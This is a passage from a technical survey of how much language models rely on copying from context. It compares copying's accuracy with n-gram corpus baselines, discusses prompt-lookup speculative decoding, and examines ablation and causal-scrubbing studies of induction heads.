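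| Fixed-state model | Extra loss on hits (nats) | Extra loss on other tokens (nats) | Gap share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.18 | 0.04 | 7% |
| Gated Linear Attention | 0.22 | 0.02 | 16% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.14 | 0.01 | 20% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.12 | −0.02 | no overall gap |

These shares are approximate. Because of rounding alone, the share for Gated DeltaNet could be anywhere from about 14% to 33%. Kimi Delta Attention does slightly better than the transformer overall, so there is no gap to divide into shares, although Arora and colleagues would assign it 100%.

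The shares are far below 82% partly because hits make up only 1.7% of this text. The extra loss on each hit is also smaller, at 0.12 to 0.22 nats, compared with 0.66 to 1.77 nats for the nine gated convolutions. Both sets of figures describe the difference between two models that can each copy to some extent, which may be only a few hundredths of a nat. They don't measure copying's share of next-token accuracy.

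Most of the remaining weakness is at long distances. DeltaNet's extra loss on hits was 0.46 nats when the earlier pair was at least 512 tokens back, compared with 0.12 for nearer pairs. Distance alone doesn't explain this, because the transformer's advantage was larger when induction had an exact match to use. For the second mention of rare tokens at least 512 tokens after the first, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that the fixed-state models were 0.52 to 0.85 nats behind the transformer if the preceding token was the same both times, but only 0.02 to 0.20 behind if it was different.

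When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single DeltaNet layer specifically for recall, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of about 16,000 tokens, so a fixed state isn't necessarily too small for the task. In the language models, repeating sentences within the training text and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context closed the gap on distant hits. A comparison of architectures on hits therefore depends on how the models were trained as well as on what the architectures can do.

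### Copying from the prompt in generated text

The counts so far are for existing documents. Speculative decoding, a method for speeding up text generation, provides a count for a model's own output. A program drafts several tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass, which usually takes little longer than generating a single token. The model keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from its own choice. In prompt-lookup decoding, the draft is the text that followed an earlier match in the prompt or the output so far. The acceptance rate is the share of drafted tokens the model keeps.

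This rate varies widely with the type of output. *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (Norgren, 2026) reports that it is nearly 100% for structured tool calls, the formatted requests a model sends to other programs, and can fall below 10% for free-form prose. These are round figures from a company that builds such software, but the contrast is plausible because the names of a tool and its settings are often already in the prompt, and the request has to repeat them exactly.

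An acceptance rate is closer to reliability than to coverage, because it leaves out every position where the program drafted nothing. The running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model had generated the text, and the program drafted one token at a time using the longest match:

| Minimum match length | Tokens drafted | Tokens accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted share of all 14 tokens |
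|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 21% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 14% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 7% |

The acceptance rate doubles while the share of the text that copying supplies falls by two thirds. To compare an acceptance rate with the other counts, we also need to know how often the program made a draft. Long drafts complicate the comparison further because the model discards everything after the first wrong token. As in Oskin's test, a draft counts as right if it agrees with the model.

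Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested prompt copying in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Their version required a match of at least three tokens and usually drafted three more. It was generally less effective than drafting with a small trained model or with extra prediction layers. The exception was code editing, where much of the output repeats the input, and copying gave two models of 8 billion parameters a larger speed-up than the trained prediction layers did. The accepted passages also varied more in length than those from trained methods and were occasionally much longer. Speed-up can't be converted directly into a share of tokens, because it also depends on how long drafting takes, and copying takes almost no time.

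A program can also draft several continuations at once, which brings its score closer to coverage. In *The N-Grammys* (Stewart, Trager and colleagues, 2024), the model checks up to 25 drafts in parallel. The drafts come first from the continuations of earlier matches, then from the model's own token-pair statistics if places remain. Matching on one token produced more accepted tokens per pass than matching on two or three, for all three models and on every test of conversation, code and mathematics. A program that can try both "sat" and "ran" has less need of a longer match to choose between them.

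## Scoring copying against n-gram statistics

Counts of repeated pairs show where copying could be right, but an n-gram table would predict many of the same tokens without using the context. To measure what copying adds, we need the accuracy of the corpus statistics alone, of copying alone, and of a predictor that uses both.

### Building the n-gram baseline

The traditional baseline predicts from a fixed number of preceding tokens. A 5-gram model, for example, looks up the last four tokens in its table and predicts the token that most often followed them. If those four tokens never occurred in sequence in the corpus, the model drops the oldest one and tries again, which is called backoff.

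Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The Count*, use a simple version known as stupid backoff. They counted sequences of up to six tokens in Dolma 3, a training corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. The score of a next token w after a history h is

S(w | h) = C(h, w) / C(h), if w has followed h in the corpus

S(w | h) = 0.4 × S(w | h′), if it hasn't

where C is a count and h′ is the history without its oldest token. Once no history is left, the score is simply how often w occurs in the corpus. The scores don't add up to one, so they can rank tokens but can't be used directly to calculate a loss.

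Suppose the text ends in "the red cat", as in the running example, and the corpus has these invented counts:

| History | Occurrences | Followed by "was" | Followed by "toy" | Followed by "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the red cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red cat | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| cat | 1,000 | 120 | 2 | 50 |

The full history has never occurred, so every score is multiplied by 0.4 at least once. "Was" scores 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30 and "toy" scores 0.10. "Sat" has never followed "red cat", so it is multiplied by 0.4 again and scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 50/1,000 = 0.008. The baseline therefore predicts "was", while longest-match copying predicts "sat", which it copies from the start of the text.

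A limit of five or six tokens is a weak test for copying, which can match any number. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit by searching the corpus with a suffix array. Their model finds s, the longest ending of the text that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and calculates

P(w | text) = C(s, w) / C(s)

This is longest-match copying with the corpus in place of the context, except that it counts the tokens that follow all the longest matches. In the example, s is "red cat", so "was" has a probability of 0.75, "toy" 0.25 and "sat" zero. If the next token is "sat", the loss is infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore report accuracy for the n-gram model alone, and calculate perplexity only after mixing its probabilities with those of a neural model.

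The test used the first 1,024 tokens of documents from every part of the Pile's validation set. The corpus was 360 billion tokens of the Pile's training set. A prediction counted as correct if the true token had a probability above one half. This slightly underestimates accuracy, because the most likely token can have a probability of one half or less.

| Predictor and positions | Correct |
|---|---|
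| 5-gram model, all positions | 29% |
| Longest match in the corpus, all positions | 47% |
| The same, matches of at least 15 tokens | over 75% |
| The same, only one successor in the corpus | 75% |
| The same, only one successor and a match of at least 13 tokens | over 80% |

More than 90% of positions had a match of at least four tokens, so the 5-gram model could nearly always use its full history. It did worse because it ignored the tokens before those four. The median match was six tokens long, much longer than the typical match within a 1,024-token context, where Kim and colleagues found many matches shorter than three tokens.

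Most of the correct predictions came from positions where the corpus had only one successor, which made up more than half of all positions. The model was right at three quarters of these, so it must have been right at fewer than one in five of the others, though the scoring rule is also stricter when several successors share the probability.

Liu and colleagues found that the model was good at completing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "Tr", but poor at predicting the first token of a name. Copying has much the same strengths, so the two methods are likely to predict many of the same tokens correctly.

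### How often n-gram rules agree with a transformer

If n-gram statistics accounted for nearly all of a transformer's predictions, copying would have little left to explain. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how much they can account for. The main models were a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on 480 million tokens of simple children's stories (TinyStories) and a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer trained on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

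Nguyen's rules use up to seven of the most recent tokens. A rule can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. One story contains the sentence "Roxy loved to climb". For the last word, the best rule kept the full stop before the sentence, replaced "Roxy" with a wildcard and kept "loved to". In the training stories, "play" most often followed that pattern. It was also the transformer's top prediction, so the rule and the transformer agreed, although both predicted the wrong word.

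At each position, Nguyen compared the transformer's probabilities with those of several hundred rules and selected the rule that came closest. Its first choice was the same as the transformer's for 79% of predictions on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. Smaller sets of rules gave lower figures:

| Rules available | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Longest match of up to seven tokens, with no choice of rule | 56.7% | 43.9% |
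| Up to the last seven tokens, with the length chosen afterwards | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, and tokens may be dropped | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, and tokens may be replaced with wildcards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the first row is a forecast, because its rule is fixed in advance and anyone with the corpus could use it to predict the transformer's next choice. In the other rows, Nguyen selected the rule after seeing the transformer's probabilities. Choosing only the match length this way adds 8 to 9 points, and choosing from the full set of rules adds 22 points on TinyStories and 24 on Wikipedia.

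With enough rules, agreement with the transformer becomes meaningless, because a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its token with certainty, would always include one that agreed. Nguyen raises this problem and answers that the best rule's probabilities also came closer to the transformer's as the set grew. On TinyStories, the largest difference in any token's probability fell, on average, from 0.38 with the fixed rule to 0.17 with the full set.

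This comparison shows that the rules fit the transformer better than the trivial ones do, but adding rules to a set can never make the best one fit worse. A stronger control would build the same number of rules from an unrelated passage and pick the one that best matches the transformer. Any agreement would then come from having many rules to choose from.

Even a rule fixed in advance can agree with a transformer that works differently. Suppose "sat" is the most common word after "cat" in the corpus. A transformer that copies "sat" from the start of the running example will agree with the corpus rule, and Nguyen's method will count the prediction as described by n-gram statistics. Copying may therefore produce some of the 79%, and some of the remaining 21% may come from using grammar or the topic of a passage. Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them, and leaves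 learning from the context out of the study.

The percentages are also higher than the transformers' own accuracy, which was 69.6% on TinyStories and 54.9% on Wikipedia. This is possible because a rule gets credit for matching the transformer's prediction even when that prediction is wrong.

Larger models seem to follow simple n-gram statistics less closely. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, gave the Pythia models 3,085 unfinished sentences, nearly all of 7 to 10 words. They compared each model's ranking of possible next words with the ranking from a 5-gram table from Wikipedia. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. Removing duplicate documents from the training data also lowered the correlation, especially for small models.

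In Nguyen's study, by contrast, agreement with the best rule hardly changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. That study chose the best rule separately for each prediction, which may hide a change that would be visible with a single fixed table. The two studies also used different texts and models, so this is only a possible explanation.

### The accuracy of copying alone

Kim and colleagues scored copying against the actual next token, which avoids these problems of agreement. They released their experiments as a preprint in 2024 and published a revised version at the NeurIPS conference as *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025). The scores below are from the preprint. The largest improvement over other interpretable models is 26 percentage points in the preprint and 25 in the published abstract, so some individual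 scores may have changed slightly.

The test texts came from BabyLM, a collection meant to resemble the language that children encounter, and from FineWeb and the Pile. Copying could search up to 1,024 tokens of context and had no access to a corpus. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the results were:

| | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying alone | 36.7% | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| GPT-2 | 46.9% | 39.0% | 52.3% |
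| First row divided by second | 78% | 44% | 71% |

The last row divides copying's accuracy by GPT-2's, but the result isn't copying's share of GPT-2's accuracy, because the same division can be done for any predictor. N-gram statistics from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, predicted 22.7% of the Pile's tokens, which is 43% of GPT-2's score. Adding the 71% for copying gives 114%, so the two figures can't both be shares of the same total.

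The shares add up to more than 100% partly because copying and the corpus statistics correctly predict many of the same tokens. Some of copying's correct predictions may also be at positions where GPT-2 was wrong. We can't tell how many from the two accuracies alone, because the 37.0% of tokens that copying gets right and the 52.3% that GPT-2 gets right could in principle not overlap at all. Even where both are right, GPT-2 may have predicted the token without copying it.

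The scores are plausible. Lindqvist and Orvieto, using the same tokenizer, found repeated pairs at 43.7% of positions in part of the Pile and 19.9% in FineWeb-Edu. Exact copying scores below these limits but fairly close to them, as we would expect if the longest match usually picked the right successor when there was one. The comparison is loose because the samples were different and the counts used contexts twice as long.

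With GPT-2's tokenizer, approximate matching raised the score on the Pile from 37.0% to 38.7%. Some of the gain comes from training the small transformer that judges similarity, not from the context. This can't matter much on the Pile, because the whole gain is 1.7 points. But on FineWeb with LLaMA-2's tokenizer, approximate matching supplied 8.7 of the 28.3 points, so calling the total "copying" would be misleading.

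A rule that gives partial credit for overlapping tokens would avoid most of this problem. The circuit D'Angelo and colleagues analysed does this with one number for each position in the context, and a researcher could fit those few numbers on a separate text. Such a rule couldn't match different words with similar meanings, so its gain over exact copying would come from the context alone.

### Dividing the credit between copying and the corpus

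Kim and colleagues also built a predictor that uses both the corpus and the context. At each position, it finds the longest exact match in each and uses the longer of the two if that match exceeds the same threshold of 8 or 9 tokens. Otherwise, it uses approximate copying.

On the Pile, with OpenWebText as the corpus and GPT-2's tokenizer, the three accuracies were:

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
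| N-gram statistics alone | 22.7% |
| Approximate copying alone | 38.7% |
| Both | 42.7% |

Copying's contribution to the 42.7% depends on the order in which we add the two sources. If we add copying first, it contributes 38.7 points and the corpus contributes the remaining 4.0. If we add the corpus first, it contributes 22.7 points and copying contributes the remaining 20.0. Copying's share of the total is 91% in the first case and 47% in the second.

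Both results are correct. The first measures how well we can predict a text from its own earlier tokens, while the second measures how much those tokens improve predictions that already use the corpus statistics.

We can also average over the two orders:

average credit = ½ × (copying alone + both − corpus alone)

For copying, this is ½ × (38.7 + 20.0) = 29.35 points, and for the corpus it is ½ × (22.7 + 4.0) = 13.35. The two add up to 42.7, which makes the average attractive for a summary. (In game theory, it is known as the Shapley value.)

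Suppose the combined predictor kept every correct prediction of either source. Both sources would then be right at 22.7 + 38.7 − 42.7 = 18.7% of positions. Copying gets credit for all of these tokens if it is added first and none if it is added second, so the average credits it with half. The data don't establish that half is the right amount, since a transformer might copy nearly all of the shared tokens or predict nearly all of them from its weights.

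A different corpus can change the result substantially. With 383 billion tokens of the Pile's training set and LLaMA-2's tokenizer, the n-gram statistics alone scored 49.2%, approximate copying 38.5%, and both together 50.3%. Copying adds 38.5 points if we count it first but only 1.1 if we count it after the n-gram statistics, for an average of 19.8.

The next table compares these results with two others from the same experiments, all in percentage points:

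| Test text | Corpus | Tokenizer | Copying added first | Copying added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | OpenWebText | GPT-2 | 38.7 | 20.0 | 29.35 |
| Pile | Web text, 10.3 billion tokens | LLaMA-2 | 38.5 | 15.0 | 26.75 |
| Pile | Pile training set, 383 billion tokens | LLaMA-2 | 38.5 | 1.1 | 19.8 |
| FineWeb | Pile training set, 383 billion tokens | LLaMA-2 | 28.3 | −1.3 | 13.5 |

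In the last row, copying gets an average credit of 13.5 points even though adding it to the corpus statistics made the predictions worse. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether copying is worth adding. A study that reports it should also give the three accuracies behind it, so readers can calculate both orders.

The loss on FineWeb also shows that the results depend on how the predictor switches between sources. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the median match in the Pile's training set was six tokens, below the threshold. If Kim and colleagues' texts were similar, their predictor ignored the corpus at more than half of all positions, often in favor of approximate copying. A better switching rule might have kept more of the correct predictions from both sources. Copying added 1.1 points under this rule, but it may be able to add more under another.

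Magnusson and colleagues found a similar dependence when they combined corpus counts with transformers. Mixing the counts into a transformer's output probabilities helped less than supplying them as an additional input during training, which let the transformer learn when to rely on them.

### Corpus size and near-duplicates

Copying's gain on the Pile fell from 15.0 to 1.1 points, possibly because the second corpus was 37 times as large, because it came from the same sources as the test text, or both. These experiments can't separate the two effects.

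Longest-match statistics help more when they come from a larger corpus. Liu and colleagues mixed the probabilities from their longest-match model with those of Llama-2 70B. On the Pile's test set, statistics from the Pile's training set lowered perplexity from 4.65 to 4.20, which is a fall in loss of 0.10 nats. Adding RedPajama, with another 1.4 trillion tokens, lowered perplexity to 3.95 and loss by a further 0.06 nats.

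Long matches may also help little until the corpus is large enough. In Nguyen's Wikipedia experiment, with 4.4 billion tokens, a single longest-match rule agreed with the transformer on 42.9% of predictions when it used up to three tokens of history and 43.9% when it used up to seven. On the Pile, Liu and colleagues raised accuracy from 29% to 47% by removing a four-token limit on history. The measures differ, but we would expect this pattern because a small corpus has few long matches, and each has only a few successors to count.

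Near-duplicates cause a more serious problem. If the corpus contains a copy of a test document, the longest match will usually be in that copy, and the n-gram model can reproduce the document token by token. This raises the baseline's accuracy and makes copying appear to add little. Liu and colleagues therefore removed training documents that shared too many n-grams with the test data, which reduced the Pile's training set from about 380 to 360 billion tokens.

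Kim and colleagues used 383 billion tokens, which is close to the corpus's size before the overlapping documents were removed, so their version probably still contained them. If so, the 49.2% baseline is too high and the 1.1 points attributed to copying is too low. The error may be small, since Liu and colleagues got 47% after the clean-up with slightly stricter scoring. However, the two studies used different samples, so the two-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the overlap.

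No filter perfectly removes copies of the test text from the corpus. Liu and colleagues point out that a sentence may occur in both the corpus and a test document because someone quoted it. A real n-gram model would have that sentence in its table too. A strict filter removes such legitimate matches and makes copying look more useful, while a lenient one leaves in some copies of the test text. Reporting the result with and without the filter would show how much the filter changes it.

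### Domain and tokenizer

N-gram statistics from one kind of text are less useful for another. In a related result, Liu and colleagues found that statistics from the Pile lowered the loss of GPT-2's largest version by 0.39 nats on the Pile's test set, but lowered the loss of GPT-Neo, a model of similar size, by only 0.16. The statistics probably helped GPT-Neo less because it had trained on the Pile and GPT-2 hadn't.

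How much copying adds can also depend on the corpus used to build the n-gram table. If a text is full of technical terms that are rare in a general corpus, n-gram statistics from that corpus predict them poorly, so copying them from the context adds a lot. If the corpus comes from the same field, the table already contains the terms and copying adds less.

It's possible to change the domain of the statistics without retraining the model that uses them. Magnusson and colleagues trained transformers with a table of general n-gram counts as an extra input. They later blended in counts from mathematical, biomedical or legal text, with a weight of one quarter. The loss fell on tasks in all three fields, though less for biomedicine. The biomedical corpus had 95 billion tokens, compared with 11 and 12 billion for the others, so more text did not guarantee a larger gain. (The researchers pruned all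 three tables to about 80 gigabytes, which may have removed much of the advantage.)

The tokenizer affects copying in both directions:

| Exact copying alone | GPT-2 tokenizer | LLaMA-2 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Pile | 37.0% | 32.6% |

Lindqvist and Orvieto also counted more repeated pairs on the Pile and fewer on FineWeb-Edu when they used GPT-2's tokenizer. The differences therefore seem to come from how the tokenizers split the text, and probably not from chance in one experiment. One possible cause is that GPT-2's tokenizer splits the runs of spaces in computer code into many tokens, which are easy to copy. The Pile contains a lot of code, and FineWeb is mostly prose.

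Percentages of tokens aren't comparable between models with different tokenizers. To compare such models, researchers can score whole words or divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text.

### Why copying added so little in the novels

In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, following the copying heads added about 1.6 points, while adding copying to web statistics gained 15 to 20 points in Kim and colleagues' tests on the Pile. Much of the difference comes from the order in which the predictors are credited. Scored alone, Oskin's copy rule applied at 20% of positions in one half of the novels and matched Mistral-7B's choice at 47% of those, or about 9.4% of all positions. In the other half, it applied at 10% of positions and matched at 62% of those, or about 6.2% of all positions.

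Most of those matches brought no gain, because the word-based predictor already made the same choice. If the copy rule replaced that predictor's choice wherever it applied, the predictor must have agreed with Mistral-7B at roughly 39% and 46% of those positions already. The 1.6-point gain is copying's contribution when it is added second. Averaged over both orders, as before, its contribution is about 5.5 and 3.9 points.

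These averages are still far below the 20 to 29 points on the Pile. One reason is that the Pile includes code and scientific papers, which repeat exact sequences much more than novels do. Exact copying scored only 17 to 20% even on web pages. Oskin's rule also made no prediction at 80 to 90% of positions, which avoids many bad copies but gives up any correct ones at those positions.

The word-based predictor may also have included some copying. Oskin describes the heads' contribution as what they add beyond a count of earlier occurrences. If the predictor used such counts from the same text, it already performed a simple form of induction, and the 1.6 points measure only the benefit of choosing a better occurrence. An n-gram table built from a separate corpus is a better baseline because it excludes these counts.

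Context length can't explain the smaller gain, since Oskin's 2,048-token windows were twice as long as the contexts in the other study. However, Oskin measured agreement with the model rather than accuracy, so the similarity between Oskin's 1.6 points and the 1.1 points with the Pile's training set doesn't confirm either figure. Both results do show that copying adds little when the baseline already predicts most of the same tokens.

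### Comparisons with newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Mistral-7B from 2023, so neither comparison is strong evidence about models from 2025 and 2026. Recent studies of n-gram statistics also use older or smaller models. Jacobs and Grobol's largest model had 2.8 billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues trained their models in 2026, but the largest had only 1 billion parameters. Their study measured the value of corpus counts and didn't score copying separately.

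Their result is still relevant to the choice of baseline. A standard transformer needed 46 to 89% more computation to reach the same loss on general text as one with the n-gram table. Transformers of this size evidently hadn't learned everything in the corpus counts. But the largest one was trained on at most 40 billion tokens, while the table came from a corpus about 150 times as large. Part of the gain must come from text outside the transformer's training data, and a model trained on the whole corpus might benefit less from the table.

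Old ratios don't carry over to a new model. Suppose a new model used GPT-2's tokenizer and predicted 65% of the Pile's tokens correctly. Exact copying would still score 37.0%, because its accuracy depends only on the text and the tokenizer. Dividing 37.0% by 65% would give 57% instead of 71%, even if the new model copied exactly as much as GPT-2 did.

A more useful comparison would run copying, an n-gram table and the new model on the same positions, and record which of the three are right at each one. In the first section's invented text of 1,000 positions, the table is right at 280, copying at 220, and both at 180, so copying is right at 40 positions where the table is wrong. If the model is also right at 30 of those 40, copying can account for these correct predictions, which make up 3% of the text, but the table can't. The model may also copy some of the 180 tokens that both methods get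 right, but comparing correct answers can't show how many.

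## Switching off induction heads in a trained model

Comparing correct answers can't show whether a model copied a token or predicted it from its weights. Researchers can instead ablate the model's induction heads, which means switching them off, and see which predictions get worse. The usual procedure is:

1. Rank all heads by prefix-matching score, their attention on repeated random tokens to the token that induction would copy.
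2. Ablate a fixed share of the heads, starting with the highest scores.
3. Ablate the same number of random heads as a control.
4. Run the intact model and the ablated ones on the same text, and compare the loss at each token.

The last step is most useful if it separates tokens by position and type. If the heads copy from the context, ablating them should raise the loss more as the context gets longer, and most at repeated-bigram positions. If the loss rises just as much where nothing repeats, the heads probably do something else as well.

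### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

A head adds a vector to the current position, and an ablation has to put something in its place:

- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts.
- Resampling ablation uses the head's output on another text, chosen at random.

Suppose for simplicity that a head's output is a single number, which averages 4 over ordinary text and is 6 at the position of interest. Zero ablation changes it by 6 and mean ablation by only 2. The later layers were trained with an input of around 4, so zero ablation may do harm just by removing this average. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses mean ablation for this reason, though its results also held with zero ablation.

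The mean can be an unusual value too. If the head outputs 8 when it finds a match and 0 when it doesn't, the mean could be 4, which the head may never output. Resampling always inserts an output that the head does produce, but it can add misleading information. If the other text contains a match that leads to "ran", the inserted output will promote "ran" in a text where it makes no sense.

Some ablations change a head's attention scores instead of its output. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* sets the scores to minus infinity for zero ablation and to their mean for mean ablation. If all the scores at a position are equal, the head spreads its attention evenly and still adds the average of the values in the current text. "Mean ablation" may therefore remove different things in different studies.

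### Choosing the control

Random heads make a good control only if few of them are induction heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* therefore excludes the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from its controls. Choosing control heads from the same layers as the induction heads also helps, since removing a head from an early layer disturbs every later layer.

If the ablated set is too large, no separate control set can match it layer by layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B, where induction heads were concentrated. The group contained more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, so a control with the same number of heads in each layer had to share 222 heads with it. Ablating this control removed 90.5% of the model's gain from repeated text, but because the sets overlapped so much, the result shows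 little about either.

Small models are a problem for a different reason. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained three models on the Pile and tested them on 19 few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains worked examples. They ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or as many random heads, and measured the change relative to the intact model's score:

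| Model size | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion parameters | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% |

In the smallest model, removing random heads improved the score by nearly as much as removing induction heads lowered it. Much of either change could therefore be noise. The 2% figure is also misleading, because this model has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and even one head per layer is 8% of the total. Only three of the 12 selected heads had a positive copying score, so most of the heads removed as induction heads weren't copying.

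### The first ablations, in small models

Olsson and colleagues ablated individual heads in models with one to six layers, at many points in training. In each of more than 50,000 ablations, they set one head's output to zero and measured the loss on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. They did not ablate the heads of their larger models because the computation required grows faster than the number of parameters.

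Olsson and colleagues compared two versions of the experiment. In a full ablation, removing a head also changes where later heads attend. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first run the intact model and record all its attention weights, then remove the head and rerun the model with those weights held fixed. The choice matters most for previous-token heads. Fully ablating them removes the information about preceding tokens that an induction head uses to find a match, so copying should fail. With the weights held fixed, the induction head still attends to the right token, and the previous-token head looks much less important. Their main results come from the pattern-preserving version.

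In small models without feed-forward layers, induction heads seemed to account for almost all of the token-loss difference. This is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, and it measures how much the model benefits from the additional context. Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence strong for these models but only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers, where a head's output can affect predictions in more complicated ways. For example, removing a head may disrupt a feed-forward layer by shifting its input, even if the head had no useful function there. In their six-layer model with feed-forward layers, one induction head had the opposite effect on the measure from the others, and they could not explain why.

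### What the token-loss difference leaves out

When an ablation raises the loss at both positions, the two increases partly cancel:

change in token-loss difference = increase in loss at the 50th token − increase in loss at the 500th

Here are three invented ablations of the same model, with losses in nats:

| Heads ablated | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
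| None | 2.90 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| Heads that copy from the context | 2.95 | 2.75 | 0.20 |
| Heads that help equally everywhere | 3.40 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| Heads that help mostly near the start | 3.20 | 2.60 | 0.60 |

Ablating the copying heads halves the difference between the losses at the two token positions, though it raises the sum of the two losses the least. Ablating the heads that help everywhere raises each loss by half a nat and leaves the difference unchanged. The last ablation raises both losses but still improves the model's score on this measure.

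This improvement also occurs in practice. In the attention-only models, ablating most heads other than induction heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the model can use the context instead late in a text, but not near the start.

### Backups and chains of heads

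Ablating one head at a time can badly misjudge its importance if it works with others. Suppose two heads copy the same tokens and either is enough. Removing one does no harm, and removing both stops the copying. Now suppose that a previous-token head and an induction head form a chain, and copying needs both. Removing either one stops it:

| Arrangement | Harm from removing the first head | Harm from removing the second | Harm from removing both |
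|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Chain | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The separate effects add up to 0% in one case and 200% in the other, so neither set can be read as shares of a total. If we average over the two orders of removal, as in the earlier calculation of credit, each head gets 50% in both cases.

Real models show signs of both arrangements. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and measured how much of the gain on repeated random text this destroyed. The share was lowest in GPT-2-large (3.6%) and GPT-2-medium (4.7%), and the highest in any model was 63.7%. The paper attributes the low values to other heads compensating. But GPT-2-large has 720 heads, so its remaining induction heads may have just kept copying as they did before the ablation.

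In four of the models, the separate effects of removing the five heads and removing the rest of their group added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. We would expect this if the heads formed a chain. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found a similar case in Pythia 1B, where ablating the induction heads stopped the copying almost completely, as did ablating a separate set of previous-token heads.

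Training can also affect how many backup heads a model has. Sabry and Belz trained some of their models on extra sequences of 20 random tokens, each repeated once. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads formed in earlier layers as a result, but ablating them did less harm. The score fell by 4.9% instead of 22.6% in the smallest model, and by 10.3% instead of 14.6% in the next. They think the extra sequences led to more heads that can replace one another, although noise in the smallest model's results makes this uncertain.

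Ablating all the induction heads at once prevents some from compensating for the loss of others. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* did this in three Qwen2.5 models, using artificial sequences in which short blocks of tokens recur in varying order. Zero ablation reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models.

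In the same study, researchers ablated a single head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that attends to the previous token, then examined an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the one from the right context.

### Testing the simple account of an induction head

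Removing a head can show that the model uses it, but not what the head does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the standard explanation of induction heads with a method called causal scrubbing. The method replaces every input that the explanation treats as irrelevant with the value that input has on another text. If the explanation is complete, the loss should stay the same.

They studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of which were induction heads. They measured loss only after tokens for which copying usually improves on bigram statistics. On these tokens, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the two induction heads received a different text, the loss rose to 0.213. The researchers then calculated how much of this increase of 0.053 each explanation recovered:

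share recovered = (0.213 − loss under the explanation) / 0.053

The simple account makes three claims about an induction head. Its query depends only on the current token, its keys depend only on the previous-token head, and its values depend only on the tokens it attends to. Applying all three claims at once recovered just 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then refined the account step by step:

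| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus queries and keys that use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus heads that gather copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Plus exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

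The first refinement was necessary because first-layer heads often attend to the current token and so change its vector in a predictable way, and an induction head has to work with the changed vector. The second refinement allows longer matches, so that a match on "the red cat" can count for more than a match on "cat".

The third refinement concerns three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All the copies have the same vector at this stage, so the result is the same as if the heads attended only to the current token. The last refinement covers cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

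In every row, the joint figure is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the simple account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. The errors in the three parts therefore seem nearly independent, and an account that looks fairly accurate for each part can still fail as a whole.

Copying also accounts for much of the effect beyond the 35%, because most of the refinements describe how the model represents tokens and finds matches, and the final version is still a copying mechanism. But the last 11% remains unexplained, even in a tiny model and on tokens chosen because copying helps there. The recovered share is lower over all tokens. We therefore can't treat the harm from ablating an induction head as the contribution of one-token copying, and the gap could be wider in a larger model.

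### Induction heads and function-vector heads

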